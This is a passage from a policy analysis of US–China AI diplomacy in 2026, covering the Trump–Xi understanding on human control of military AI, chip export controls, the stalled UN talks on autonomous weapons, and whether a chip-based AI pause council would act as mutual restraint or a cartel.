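Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described broader aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. If they did, they would begin to agree on what makes a model dangerous, which any later limit based on models' abilities would require.

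President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

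The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is one leader's proposal, and the quoted words do not mention military operations. Until both governments publish the same text, Bessent's description is evidence of what the US government wants people to believe was agreed.

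The understanding would require little of either side even if both confirmed it. Bessent did not say what makes a military action "major", or whether a human who approves a hundred targets a minute is "involved". Neither government can see whether a person or software gave an order inside the other's command system. And neither obviously wants to let software start a war, so the commitment is shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues.

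American plans for smaller weapons, however, would increase the use of AI. In a speech on 30 September, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

Trump's remarks suggest that he is unlikely to agree to a halt. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd reports that he also said "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes this has a strong reason to refuse any limit that might lose him the lead, and to suspect that his rival would cheat.

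On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The best Nvidia chip China can buy is still the second-tier H200, which requires a licence. The Straits Times reports that China has ordered few H200s as it tries to develop its own chips, though Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

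These controls use the same bottleneck as the draft treaty, but for a different purpose. They slow one competitor and leave the other free to continue, so they restrain the spread of AI but not its development. They could give Washington something to trade for a mutual limit, as the battleships it was building did in 1922. But they also give China a reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can monitor, and the more China succeeds, the harder a later agreement would be to verify.

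### Autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Once a person activates them, these weapons choose and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under a 1980 convention that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

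A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting formal negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

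Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked negotiations. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, which about 100 countries supported. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the plan.

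In the same week, the United States announced an agreement with China on human control of major military actions and opposed binding rules on weapons that choose their own targets. The two positions are consistent if it wants to avoid an accidental war with China but stay free to use such weapons against everyone else. This fits a pattern of great powers preferring loose understandings with each other to rules that every country helps write.

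The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as the campaign against landmines did in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize them, but it would leave the countries most able to build them free to continue.

### Mutual restraint or a cartel?

Two or three governments could probably slow AI by controlling chips, because so few companies make them. Whether this would count as decentralized restraint depends partly on whose point of view one takes.

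The best case for the Council starts with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Each would accept the same limit, inspect the other and be able to block the other's decisions, with nobody above them. This is more equal than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep a weapon it forbids to the rest. Smaller countries that joined could still buy chips and run existing models, and they would be safer if the two leaders stopped racing. The Council could also add members. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, would have the leverage to demand a seat. As long as Washington and Beijing distrust each other, each also has a reason to expose the other's abuses.

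The strongest argument that it would be a cartel concerns its effect on other countries. Chips are used throughout the economy, so a government that can deny them can damage another country's banks, hospitals and universities as well as its AI laboratories. Most countries would have no vote on the limits, who gets an exemption or when the pause ends. The two leaders would keep the strongest existing models and could agree to exempt each other's favoured projects. Their rivalry would not protect other countries from decisions that suited them both. The nuclear powers, for example, are rivals but still unite to resist other countries' calls for them to disarm.

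The second case is stronger for the draft as written. Its Council would come closer to a world enforcer than anything in history, since it could monitor chips in every member country and cut off countries that refused to join. It would differ from Bostrom's singleton mainly because either founder could paralyse it with a veto. This would protect against tyranny while the two remain rivals, but the protection would disappear if they became partners, or if one fell so far behind that its veto no longer mattered.

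A less centralized AI agreement could borrow the Montreal Protocol's double majority, of developing countries and of the rest, to decide when the pause ends. It could also share inspection results with every member, and let a country that disputed a ruling keep its chips under seal while others reviewed the case. The United States and China would be less likely to accept this version because they would lose some control. But if they insisted on sole control even over when the pause ends, other countries would have good reason to suspect that the pause was meant to preserve the two leaders' position as well as everyone's safety.
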